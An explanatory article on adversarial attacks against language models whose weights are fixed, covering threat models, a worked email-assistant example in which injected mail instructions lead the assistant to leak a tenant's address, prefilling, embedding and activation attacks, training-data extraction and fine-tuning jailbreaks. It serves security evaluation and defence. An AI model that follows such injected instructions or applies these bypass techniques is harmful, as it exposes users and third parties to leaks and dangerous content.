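# Attacks on large language models with fixed weights: what the attacker is assumed to do, and what harm can follow

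## What it means to attack a model whose weights are fixed

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question or complete a half-written program, and companies have used this ability to build chatbots, coding tools and email assistants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, of which language models are the best-known type.

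Developers of large language models try to prevent some outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon, a stranger's home address, or a chapter of somebody's novel. An adversarial attack is an input chosen to get such an output anyway. Many attacks require only an ordinary account, which lets the attacker type any input and read the model's response. The fixed-weights assumption is that the attacker can use the model but cannot change its weights, the numbers learned in training.

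### Tokens, weights and p(y | x)

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A small separate program splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model takes this sequence of numbers and computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the reply is complete.

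A language model computes its output through a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. During training, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the weights whenever the model's output misses its target. The period of use after training is called inference time, and ordinary use does not change the weights. Even recent "reasoning" systems, which use extra computing power on intermediate steps before they answer, run those steps on the same weights.

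A chatbot can use a person's name ten messages after the person gives it, without any change to the weights, because the software feeds the whole conversation back in with every new message. Features advertised as "memory" usually leave the weights unchanged too, storing notes and pasting them into later inputs.

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $\theta$ for the weights. The model is then a probability distribution over outputs given an input, built up one token at a time:

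$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

An attacker under the fixed-weights assumption takes the trained weights $\theta$ as given and chooses the input $x$, or part of it. When the weights are understood to be constant, writers shorten $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to $p(y \mid x)$.

The formula also shows that an attack rarely works like a key in a lock. If $B$ is the set of outputs that the developer wants to prevent, an input $x$ produces one of them with probability

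$$p(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} p(y \mid x),$$

and the attacker's aim is to find an $x$ that makes this number large. It need not be very large. The same input can get a refusal on one draw and the forbidden answer on the next, and an attacker who can afford to ask again will.

### Where the developer's protections sit

Three protections will come up throughout, and each acts on a different part of that formula.

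The system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message, such as an instruction to act as a polite financial assistant and keep answers short. It is part of $x$, in the same token sequence as the user's message and any documents the system has fetched, although developers mark the boundaries and train the model to give the system prompt priority. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this single channel for instructions and data. They compare the problem to SQL injection, in which a website runs text that a visitor typed into a form as a command to its database.

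Refusal training changes $\theta$. After its first round of training, on internet text, a model will continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on example answers written by people and on people's preferences between answers, so that it will probably refuse a request for, say, a bomb recipe. The forbidden continuation may still have some probability. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can target these later rounds of training to try to bring back behavior the developer trained the model to suppress.

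Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user, and block what they classify as harmful. They change neither $x$ nor $\theta$. The user sees only the samples from $p(y \mid x)$ that the filters let through, so an attack that works on the model alone can fail on a product that uses filters.

### The definition and what it left out

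In her blog post *Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Lilian Weng (2023), who then led a team at OpenAI working on the safe behaviour of its models, considered a generative model $p(\cdot)$ that returns a sample $y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)$. She defined an adversarial attack as one that finds an input $x$ for which $y$ violates the model's built-in safe behaviour. She assumed that "the attacks only happen at inference time, meaning that model weights are fixed."

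"Built-in safe behaviour" means the behaviour the developer intended, so the same output can count as a successful attack on one model and an ordinary answer from another. This makes success difficult to judge. Weng noted that judging it on generative tasks takes either a very good classifier or a human reader.

Her examples of a violation were unsafe content on illegal topics, leaked private information and leaked training data. Yet her introduction had already said that the post would not cover extracting pre-training data and private knowledge, or poisoning the training process. Leaving both out is a reasonable way to limit the length of a blog post, but extraction fits her assumption that the weights are fixed, while poisoning does not. Poisoning means planting material in the data from which a model will learn, so the attacker influences what $\theta$ becomes. In extraction, the developer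 has already finished training, and the attacker looks for an $x$ that makes the model output a passage encoded in its weights.

Later classifications also group data extraction with other attacks made through a model's input. One of the main distinctions Vassilev and colleagues make is between attacks at training time and attacks at inference time, and they list information extraction under direct prompting, alongside jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent). Geiping, Stein and colleagues, in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, count data extraction among the behaviours that an adversarial input can force, and argue that such attacks extend well beyond jailbreaking.

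### What image classifiers had that language models lack

Research on adversarial inputs is older than chatbots, and for years it dealt mostly with images. An image classifier $f$ takes an image and returns a label. In the standard example, a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After researchers change the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

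Researchers turned this into a problem with two clear limits. The attacker had to stay close to the original picture, and success meant a wrong label:

$$\text{find } x_{\text{adv}} \text{ with } \lVert x_{\text{adv}} - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x_{\text{adv}}) \ne f(x)$$

Here $x$ is a picture that the classifier labels correctly, and the double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change to any single pixel value. A common choice of $\varepsilon$ was 8/255, which allowed each value to change by at most eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Anyone could subtract one picture from the other to check that the change was within the limit, and read the classifier's label to check that the attack had succeeded, so two laboratories using the same pictures and the same $\varepsilon$ could compare results.

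The closeness limit was needed because the right label depends on the picture, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack, so the rules had to keep the picture essentially the same. A language model that should never give out a bomb recipe should not do so whatever the input is, so the attacker has no need to stay close to a starting text. Researchers therefore almost always allow any input, including a role-play, a very long document, a string of gibberish, or a friendly conversation over many turns.

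Attacks on image classifiers are more manageable to study than attacks on language models because pixel values behave almost like continuous quantities. A researcher who can see the weights can calculate which direction of change increases the classifier's error most and move that way step by step. For some classifiers, one can even prove that no alteration within a given distance changes the label. The number of possible inputs does not explain the difference, since it can be far larger for images. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ possible inputs of twenty tokens, while a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and, if each may take up to 17 settings, roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted alterations.

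Robustness is harder to prove or test for text than for images. Tokens are discrete, with no halfway point between two words, and researchers have not agreed on which changes to an input a proof should cover. Rando and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, numerical optimization, which found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, did poorly on language models, and people writing attacks by hand still found worse failures than automated methods did. This leaves developers without a dependable way to find the worst-case attacks and train against them.

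Without the second limit, a person or another model must judge whether an output counts as a success. If a model answers a dangerous question with confident nonsense, it has not refused, and many tests have scored this as a success for the attacker. An output can also be harmful on its face but give the user nothing new, as when a user pastes in a harmful paragraph and asks for it back. Rando and colleagues give this as a case that reveals no meaningful weakness.

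Rando and colleagues themselves present a reasonable counterargument. The limit to small pixel changes was always a stand-in, since real attackers on real classifiers never had to respect it. Researchers kept it because resisting small changes was necessary for security and hard enough to be interesting. On this view, nothing of value has been lost, and the field has begun working on the actual security problem. That seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't restore a way of measuring progress. One could add that "never output this" is a simpler rule than "label every picture correctly", but a person can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones, and then there is no single output to forbid. The older problem was still largely unsolved when Rando and colleagues wrote, even with both limits in place and a decade of work, which is a bad sign for the version without them.

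The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2023) also lists how these models differ from earlier targets: they are very large, they generate text, they carry context from one turn to the next, many accept images or sound, and developers build them into bigger systems. An attacker may therefore reach the model through a web page it reads, without typing anything to it.

### Three harms, and who bears them

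*Unsafe content.* Suppose a developer has trained a homework helper for ten-year-olds not to insult people, and a pupil finds a way of asking that gets a rude limerick about a classmate. The pupil gets what they wanted, and the person hurt is the classmate, who never used the program. In more serious cases too, the user gets what they wanted, and so is unlikely to complain, while other people may be harmed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

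*Private information.* A dentist's booking assistant can read the appointment book, and a caller gets it to reveal that a neighbour is coming in on Tuesday at ten. The person harmed here is the neighbour, who has no part in the conversation and may never learn of it. The appointment book is part of the input $x$, whereas a telephone number from a web page in the training data may be encoded in the weights $\theta$. A better access rule would protect the appointment book but not the telephone number. Sometimes the information describes the user. An outsider can hide instructions in an email that the user's assistant will read (a prompt injection), and the assistant may then pass on the user's details.

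*Training data.* Training can encode a particular passage in a model's weights, which is called memorization, and a prompt can get it out again, which is called extraction. A model that recites a well-known nursery rhyme word for word shows both. Nobody objects to the recital of a centuries-old rhyme, but if the passage is a living poet's work, the rights holder has a grievance. Only exact or nearly exact reproduction counts as extraction. As Rando and colleagues observe, a model could give much of the plot of a Harry Potter book without having been trained on the book, because reviews, fan discussions and Wikipedia pages also describe the plot. If the memorized passage is a private letter, the people named in it have a grievance too, so a leak of training data can also be a leak of private information.

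Vassilev and colleagues also include attempts to make a system unavailable to its other users, and Geiping and colleagues include attempts to misdirect it. In the three cases above, though, the model outputs something it should not, and the harm usually falls on someone outside the exchange.

### What follows for the attacker and the developer

Attacking a model with fixed weights does not change its weights $\theta$. If an input $x$ gets a forbidden answer one time in five, it will keep doing so at that rate, provided that nothing around the model changes. Attackers can therefore save, share and sell the attacks that work. The developer can close an attacker's account, but the same text will work just as well for someone else.

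To stop an attack on a fixed model, the developer has to change the weights by further training, or change the model's surroundings by rewriting the system prompt or adding a filter. Rando and colleagues write that developers often do one or the other as soon as somebody reports a new attack. So "fixed" means that the attacker cannot change the weights, though the developer may still change the model. Developers update closed models without announcement, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is still the same. A published result on a closed model therefore describes only the version tested on that date.

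Fixed weights also help the defender. A developer can run the same attack a thousand times, count the model's failures, repair the model and run the attack again. Security staff cannot repeat tests on an organisation's people as easily, because people grow tired or wary.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer can release a better version but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, cannot recall the old one, so an attack that works on a downloaded copy keeps working for as long as anyone has that copy. Anyone with a copy can also alter the weights directly, but someone who does so is no longer the kind of attacker Weng defined.

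## Writing down who the attacker is and what they can do

Weng assumes only that attackers cannot change the model's weights. This covers both a teenager typing into a free chatbot and a research group that has downloaded a model, can read its internal values and runs a search program for a month. A model that withstands the teenager may quickly fail against the research group, so a test result means little unless the tester says which kind of attacker the test simulates.

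Security researchers use the term "threat model" for a statement of who the attacker is and what they can do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the weaknesses a model is tested for, together with the actions and information available to the attacker. (Red-teaming means playing the attacker to find weaknesses before real attackers do.) A threat model usually covers six things: the attacker's goal, the inputs they control, what they see, what they know, what resources they have, and what counts as success.

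As an example, suppose a developer sells an assistant called Tern through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive the reply. The developer keeps the weights private. One customer, a lettings agency, connects Tern to the mailboxes of its forty staff, where it summarises new messages, looks up old ones, and drafts and sends replies.

### The six lines

"Make Tern misbehave" is too vague a goal to test. Verma and colleagues mention a hostile journalist who wants a false statement from a model, and a state-backed group that wants to extract a closed model's parameters and build a rival service. The journalist can stop after one bad answer, while extracting the parameters might take a very long series of queries, most of which look harmless. A usable goal specifies what the attacker would obtain, such as one particular tenant's new address.

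The input $x$ usually has several writers, and an attacker rarely controls all of it. The agency's input contains a system prompt, a staff member's request, the earlier turns of the conversation, the results of a mailbox search and the text of the emails. In most consumer products, as Verma and colleagues explain, the software inserts what the user types into a template that the user cannot edit. An API customer writes the template. The customer's software also sends the whole conversation with each call, so the customer can often include earlier turns that never took place. The customer may also set parameters such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. Anybody who can email the agency controls a piece of $x$ without having an account, although a staff member decides when Tern reads it.

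The more an attacker can see, the faster they can learn from failed attempts. Suppose Tern refuses two rewordings of the same request. Someone who sees only the replies can't tell which attempt came closer to working. Someone who also sees token probabilities can tell that one of them made the refusal less likely, and can build on it. Someone who sees the weights can calculate which changes to the input look promising before trying any. Developers may also reveal more than they intend. Verma and colleagues point to an API setting for raising or lowering the odds of chosen tokens, which attackers can use to work out the token probabilities. The person who emails the agency sees nothing unless a reply comes back.

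Vassilev and colleagues use three terms for what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the interfaces provided for normal use. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the parameters but not the training data. Language model researchers usually define the terms more narrowly, using white-box access to mean seeing the weights and internal values and black-box access to mean seeing only the outputs. Someone who downloads one of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public but whose training data are not, therefore has white-box access in the researchers' usual sense but gray-box access in Vassilev and colleagues' sense. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but justify it as a way to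 test a system against the worst case. Knowledge of the safeguards also belongs on this line, since an attacker who has it can adapt, as do simpler facts, such as that the agency uses Tern.

An attacker can need different access to prepare an attack than to carry it out. For example, they may search for an effective input on a downloaded model and then type it into a closed product. Verma and colleagues classify such an attack by the highest access it needs at either stage. It is more useful for a tester to record the access needed at each stage, because the developer of the closed product can restrict only the later one.

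Descriptions of an attacker most often omit the budget, meaning the queries, money, accounts and skilled time available. An input that works once in a hundred independent attempts will probably fail for an attacker who gets three tries, but will almost certainly work at least once for one who gets five hundred. The number of accounts needs its own figure, because if a developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, the attacker can't get past that limit with money alone.

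A threat model needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack, and someone to apply it. One useful rule, from *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), separates attacks that make the model output harmful text from those that make it carry out an action, such as calling a tool or writing a file. Tern writing malicious code in a reply is the first kind of success, and Tern running that code is the second. The paper draws this distinction because the two need different defences, content filters for text and access controls and isolation for actions.

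### When the user is the victim

For unsafe content, the attacker is usually the person typing the prompts, and the developer's remedies (refusal training, filters and closing the account) all act against that person.

In a prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong. A staff member at the agency asks Tern to summarise the morning's post, one message contains instructions addressed to the assistant, and Tern follows them. The victim may be the staff member, the agency or a tenant whose details are in the mailbox. Closing the staff member's account would punish the wrong person, and a filter for dangerous topics may find nothing, because "forward this message" is an ordinary request apart from its source. The agency can do more than the developer to prevent harm. It can limit which mailboxes Tern reads for a given request and require a person to approve anything sent outside the agency.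 The developer can train the model to give less authority to text inside emails.

The terms obscure this difference. Verma and colleagues note that authors use "prompt injection" both when a user types text to override the developer's instructions (direct) and when an outsider contaminates material the model will read (indirect). Vassilev and colleagues also use the phrase, without a qualifier, for the user's version. Anyone comparing two "prompt injection" results therefore has to check whether the attacker was the user or an outsider.

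The same kind of attacker can cause different kinds of harm. An agency employee who asks Tern to find a colleague's sick note is a malicious user seeking private information, and the remedy is to give Tern no more access than the employee has. The business that deploys a model can also be the target. Verma and colleagues describe a study in which researchers attacked a fictional food-delivery service built on GPT-4, whose assistant could place orders and check whether a customer was due a refund. The sensible protection in that case is for the database to check every request itself.

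### Three published threat models, line by line

Threat models can differ widely, as three recent studies show. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that wraps harmful requests in short cyberpunk stories and asks models to analyse them. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches automatically for inputs that get models to answer harmful questions. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 patterns in which a model infers a sensitive intention from indirect cues and acts on it without any check.

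| | Bisconti and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Harmful content in several risk areas | An answer to a given harmful question | Several, including plans or code for sensitive purposes and leaks of text in the conversation |
| Inputs | One text message; no control of system prompt or settings | The prompt | Any public input in principle; text only in the tests, over one or more turns |
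| Sees | The reply | Open models: weights and gradients. Commercial models: replies and the probabilities of the top tokens, up to 20 for OpenAI's | The reply |
| Knows | Nothing specific to the model | Open models: all parameters. Commercial models: nothing internal | No weights, source code, training data or infrastructure |
| Budget | One message, no refinement | Repeated refinement up to a preset limit | No figure for the attacker |
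| Success | Majority vote of three judge models, with human checks | A yes-or-no verdict by a person or a classifier | A scoring guide fixed in advance; two reviewers label at least 20% of trials |
| Tested on | 26 models from nine providers | 24 models | Three commercial models and one run locally, August to September 2025 |

Bisconti and colleagues report that their attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from about a third to 94%. The result is hard to dismiss because the attacks needed no special access, long conversation or tailoring to each model. But describing the attack as "one message" understates the effort, since the team wrote its 40 stories by hand and the threat model doesn't account for the hours of skilled writing. Their list of attacker goals includes privacy intrusion and misinformation, but the stories cover only weapons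 of mass destruction, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control over AI, so the result gives no rate for privacy attacks. It is also somewhat unclear which prompts the average covers, because the overall figure in the breakdown by risk area is the same 71.3%, although the caption refers to the ten best-performing prompts.

Wang and colleagues can make a different claim, that an attacker with a search program and a suitable view of the model can find a working input for a particular question. They write the attacker's aim as

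$$\max_{P} \; \Pr\big(E(f(P), Q) = 1\big)$$

where $Q$ is the harmful question, $P$ the prompt, $f$ the target model and $E$ the evaluator, which returns 1 if the reply answers the question and is harmful. The maximum is over prompts for one $Q$, so a success need not yield a jailbreak that someone can reuse on other questions. Their "black-box" attacker also sees more than Schwarz's, who gets text alone, and a chat window normally shows no probabilities. Any difference between their results on open and on commercial models could come from the models or from what the attacker could see. One may wonder why anyone who holds the weights would bother with prompts when they could retrain the model. A likely answer is that other companies run copies of the same open model, and an attacker can prepare on their own copy and attack one of those.

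Schwarz is the most explicit about the limits of his results. He describes them as a snapshot of particular configurations between 20 August and 10 September 2025, and writes that they do not measure any provider's full security or justify a ranking. The attacker he describes could in principle send images and code, and may aim to steer agents (systems in which a model plans and calls tools), but his tests included neither those inputs nor agents. Where a pattern depended on software that reads text out of an image, he supplied text that such software would plausibly have produced. Where even that was impossible, he marked the pattern as having no empirical test. His results therefore show that given failures appeared at measured rates in text-only sessions with default settings. His 50 or 100 trials per model determine how precisely he could estimate those rates, and are not an attacker's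 budget, which is the number of attempts the attacker can make.

### Whether such results can be compared

Rando and colleagues argue that the question of which language model defence is better often has no answer, even when one team reports that its defence stops 95% of attacks and another reports 80%. Their argument has two main parts.

One part of describing the attacker is stating which inputs they can use. Rando and colleagues point out that a shared limit on pixel changes let teams attacking image classifiers compare their methods numerically. Attacks on language models have no such limit, so each team chooses its own set of attacks, and the 95% and 80% figures describe different sets.

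The other part concerns harm. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so teams use another language model as the judge, which can distort a comparison in both directions. An attack that works on the target may also work on the judge, and then it is counted as a failure. A defence whose filter is the judge model itself, or one much like it, will score almost perfectly however poor the judge is. Given both parts, and commercial systems that change without notice, Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

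Some researchers object that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack, but they see barely any improvement against the worst one. Others argue that layers of protection around a model may be enough in practice. Rando and colleagues reply that the layers do protect users, but also make a system too opaque for outsiders to test properly, and that a lack of outside scrutiny has led to serious breaches in other areas of security.

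They also propose that a paper state whether it aims to expose a real weakness or to advance the science. For papers that expose a weakness, they accept a loose definition of harm if the danger is plain. For papers that advance the science, they recommend narrow problems with formal rules, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length.

The attacker's budget can also serve as a limit. Attackers have no reason to stay close to a starting text, but they do run out of money, accounts and time. Other teams can copy a limit of, say, 1,000 queries and two accounts, and it reflects a constraint on real attackers, which the pixel limit never quite did. This solves only part of the problem, because a thousand attempts by a skilled writer are not equivalent to a thousand by a script, and someone still has to judge the answers.

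Vague definitions of harm are also a bigger problem for some attacks than for others. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of prompt injection is often clear, since the assistant either sent the unauthorised email or did not. They still list defining success as a difficulty, partly because a convincing test needs a realistic working environment, which takes a lot of work to build. Word-for-word extraction of training data is even easier to score for someone who has the original text. Rando and colleagues' argument seems strongest for unsafe content and weaker for the two kinds of leak.

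### What the public tests leave out

Two teams can agree on a threat model and still miss an attack that neither thought to include. Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried to find such gaps by sorting attacks into a grid. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026, merged duplicates into 2,521 distinct groups, and arranged these in a taxonomy with 507 entries. Merging was a large job because papers use different names for the same attack. GCG, a well-known automated method, appears under 29 names.

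The grid's four rows are the attacker's goals: getting past safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting information, and disrupting the service. Its six columns are the defences an attack gets around, such as the priority of the developer's instructions or the filter on incoming text. Iyer and colleagues placed public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, in the 24 cells. HarmBench, with 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours, covers four cells, all in the safety row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against tool-using assistants, both cover the same two cells. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or four without those that HarmBench covers only in part. Three further benchmarks, all aimed at safety training, covered no additional cells.

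None of the six benchmarks tests disruption of the service or attacks on the model's internal workings, as opposed to its handling of text, though published attacks of both kinds exist. Iyer and colleagues cite one that made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly, so the only visible sign would be a larger bill for the customer. They cite another that interferes with the probabilities of refusal words. It succeeded on 96% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG on the same set.

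The gap in coverage matters more for the two kinds of leak. The six benchmarks test theft of information only when the instructions arrive in outside material, so none covers a user who persuades the model to reveal something. Two of the 507 entries cover recall of training data.

The 25% figure deserves less weight than the empty row and column. Counting by taxonomy entries instead of cells gives about 80%, because the benchmarks are concentrated where most of the research is. Iyer and colleagues reject that measure because it confuses attention with danger. Their objection is reasonable, but counting every cell equally assumes that every cell is equally dangerous, which nobody has shown. The sorting into cells is also less certain than the sorting into rows. When a second language model re-sorted 200 attacks, it chose the same row 94.5% of the time and the same cell 80.5% of the time. Oddly,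 the cell for stealing information through material the model reads, the lettings agency's main worry, contains no attacks from the literature in Iyer and colleagues' count, yet they mark two benchmarks as testing it. The most likely explanation is that they sorted the attacks by taxonomy entry and the agent benchmarks by mechanism and goal.

Their corpus consists of English-language papers selected from a single database by unpublished rules. Companies' private tests may fill some of the gaps. Neither point gives the empty row a public benchmark.

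### Where the attacker fits in NIST's taxonomy

A shared vocabulary helps when a customer, a developer and an auditor have to discuss the same attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models, they list four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and control of resources, such as web pages or documents, that the model will read. Assuming fixed weights rules out the first two. The malicious user has query access, and the outsider has resource control.

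They sort attackers' goals into the usual three, availability, integrity and privacy, and add a fourth, misuse enablement, for attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on a system's use. Unsafe content falls under misuse enablement. Leaked mailboxes and leaked training data both fall under privacy, though they need different fixes. An outsider who makes Tern send a misleading reply to a tenant has violated integrity, even if no information leaks.

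The taxonomy gives each type of attack a code, which is useful in a test report. NIST's web page for the document by Vassilev and colleagues has a June 2025 notice of an error on the page where the index of codes begins. The privacy and misuse codes are on the next page. None of the five dimensions covers budget or success, so a code cannot replace a threat model.

### Three threat models for Tern

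The first case is unsafe content. The attacker is a stranger who opens an API account to get working instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The lettings agency is not involved. The attacker writes the system prompt and every turn of the conversation, sees the replies and any token probabilities the developer offers, and knows the published usage rules but not how the filters work. The attacker is assumed to have 20,000 queries, $500, three accounts and two weeks. The attack succeeds if a chemist who does not know how the replies were obtained judges at least one to be complete and correct. The possible victims are members of the public. Only the developer can defend against the attack, through training, filters and account monitoring. In NIST's index this is a misuse violation by prompt injection, NISTAML.018, where "injection" means something the user types.

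The attacker wants the new address of a tenant, his former partner, who has moved away from him. He controls the text and attachments of the emails he sends to the agency, but not the staff's requests or the system prompt. He sees only what reaches his own inbox. He knows the tenant's name, and he knows about Tern because the agency mentions it in its email footer. He can send perhaps twenty emails from two email addresses before someone gets suspicious. The attack succeeds if he receives the tenant's new address without a staff member approving its release, which can be checked in the agency's mail logs without a judge. A test should use invented tenants. The strongest remedy is for the agency to stop Tern from sending anything unapproved. The code is NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, listed under privacy compromises. The employee who looks for a colleague's sick note would need a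 separate threat model for the same harm, because he types his own requests and reads the answers.

For training data, suppose the attacker is a novelist who suspects that the developer trained Tern on her book. The word "attacker" may not be fair to her, but a test has to give her the same six lines. Her goal is to make Tern reproduce passages from the book. She controls the whole prompt through an ordinary API account and sees replies and any probabilities on offer. She knows nothing about the training set, but she has the text of her book, so she can supply the opening of a chapter and check what follows. Her budget is 100,000 queries and $2,000. Success might mean that Tern outputs fifty consecutive tokens that match the book, provided that the passage is not already in her prompt and Tern has no web search from which to copy it. If Tern does reproduce the book, the developer can filter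 the output now and remove the book before training the next version. The code is NISTAML.038, data extraction.

The agency's emails are irrelevant to the novelist's case as long as they only pass through Tern's input. But if the developer trains later versions on customers' messages, the tenant's address could end up in the weights, and a stranger with an API account and no access to any mailbox could try to extract it.

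## Checking that the weights really are fixed

The three threat models for Tern assume that the attacker cannot change the weights and that the developer does not change them between the test and the attack. Either assumption can be false for a real product. The developer may publish the weights, sell a service that retrains the model on a customer's files, or replace the weights several times a day. In other products the weights stay the same, but the attacker can do more than type prompts. The checklist below covers the common cases.

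| Question | What a prompt-only test is worth if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Can the attacker choose the sampling settings or write the start of the reply? | It covers the default settings only. Repeat it with those controls. |
| Can the attacker run the model on their own computer? | It gives a minimum. The attacker can also change the model's internal values and weights, and leave out the filters. |
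| Can customers retrain the model on their own data? | It covers the developer's version and no customer's version. |
| Could an outsider have written some of the training data, or handled the file of weights? | It gives almost no evidence about hidden triggers. |
| Does the developer update the weights while people use the product? | It covers one version on one date. |
| Does the system keep anything from one session to the next? | It covers whatever the system had stored when the test began. |

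### More control than a prompt gives

The mildest addition is control of the sampling settings, such as the temperature. Many APIs allow it, and software that runs a model locally usually exposes all of these settings. Raising the temperature makes rare answers more common. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a version of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had retrained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model correctly answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books. When the team drew a hundred answers to each question at a raised temperature, at least one was correct for 27.8% of the questions. Some of that increase may be luck, since a hundred draws give many chances to guess a short answer.

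An attacker who can write the start of the reply has a bigger advantage. Researchers call this prefilling. The attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens of the output, written $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$, and the model computes only what follows:

$$p_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k)$$

Refusal training mostly makes a model more likely to refuse immediately after a harmful request. If the reply already begins by agreeing, the model is unlikely to go on to refuse. Anyone who runs a model locally can write the start of its reply, which is called prefilling, and a tester should check whether a hosted API allows this too.

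In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 recent open-weight models on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried 23 kinds of opening for the model's reply, in five versions each, and counted a success only if two judge models both rated the reply harmful. When the attacker could try all 115 openings on each request, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. The lowest rate was 75%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The researchers also sent each request 115 times with no opening, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests. For that model, repeating the request alone accounts for most of the result. Developers can train models to resist prefilling. *INSEP* (2026), a proposed defence, trains on 86 openings and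 tests the model on others.

An attacker can also bypass the vocabulary. A model first replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Someone typing text can choose only among the lists that belong to real tokens, but someone running the model can enter any numbers. This gives the attacker the continuous input that made image classifiers convenient to attack. The attack requires a copy of the weights but does not change them.

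Schwinn and colleagues reported in 2024 that this attack succeeded on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests for every model in their main comparison. Two of those models had extra training to resist attacks, and three well-known prompt attacks had a 0% success rate on one of them, a version of Llama 3. A tester who used only those three attacks would have called the model secure. The 100% figure favors the attacker because it counts a request as a success if any of twenty checks during the attack found a harmful reply, and nobody checked whether the replies were correct. The models were also small and are now old. The 2026 prefilling results suggest that an attacker who holds the weights of a newer model seldom needs such an elaborate attack.

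The finding about forgotten information has held up better. Under the embedding attack, the Llama 2 model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter answered 17 of the 55 questions correctly (30.9%). Before the training meant to make it forget, it had answered 19. That training had mostly left the answers in the weights and made them harder to reach. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the attacked model got several attempts at each question and the original got one. Adding repeated sampling to the attack raised the score to 38.2%, higher than the original model's.

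Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes for a given input. An attacker who runs the model can change them partway through the computation. *Amnesia* (2026), by Raza, Matyunin and colleagues, describes such an attack, which leaves both the prompt and the weights unchanged and assumes full access to the model's internals. *Activation Surgery* (2026), a similar study mainly of Llama 4, reports a success rate of 39.8% on requests about cyberattacks, which rose to 69.1% with up to three tries. It cautions against reading much into such figures, partly because extra tries can raise the rate without making the answers more useful.

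The word "fixed" means rather little once an attacker can change a model's activations. Adding the same numbers to one layer's activations on every input has the same effect as editing that layer's weights once. Raza and colleagues describe earlier work that weakened a model's refusals either by removing one pattern from its activations or by editing its weights so that the pattern could not arise. Both methods need the same access, so a threat model that allows changes to activations might as well allow changes to weights.

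### When the weights change

Keeping a model's weights private does not keep them fixed, because some developers sell fine-tuning through an API. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The customer uploads the examples, and the developer trains the model, keeps the weights and serves the new version to that customer. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) tested what an attacker could do by controlling only the uploaded data, against a provider that filters the data, adds protective training and audits the result. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4 series, with no loss of ordinary performance. Those models are a generation or more behind, and providers may have tightened their checks.

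The customer needn't intend any harm. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples alone can weaken the refusals of a model trained to follow instructions. If the lettings agency paid to have Tern fine-tuned on its old correspondence, the developer's refusal test results would no longer apply to the version its staff use, and somebody would have to run the test again on that version.

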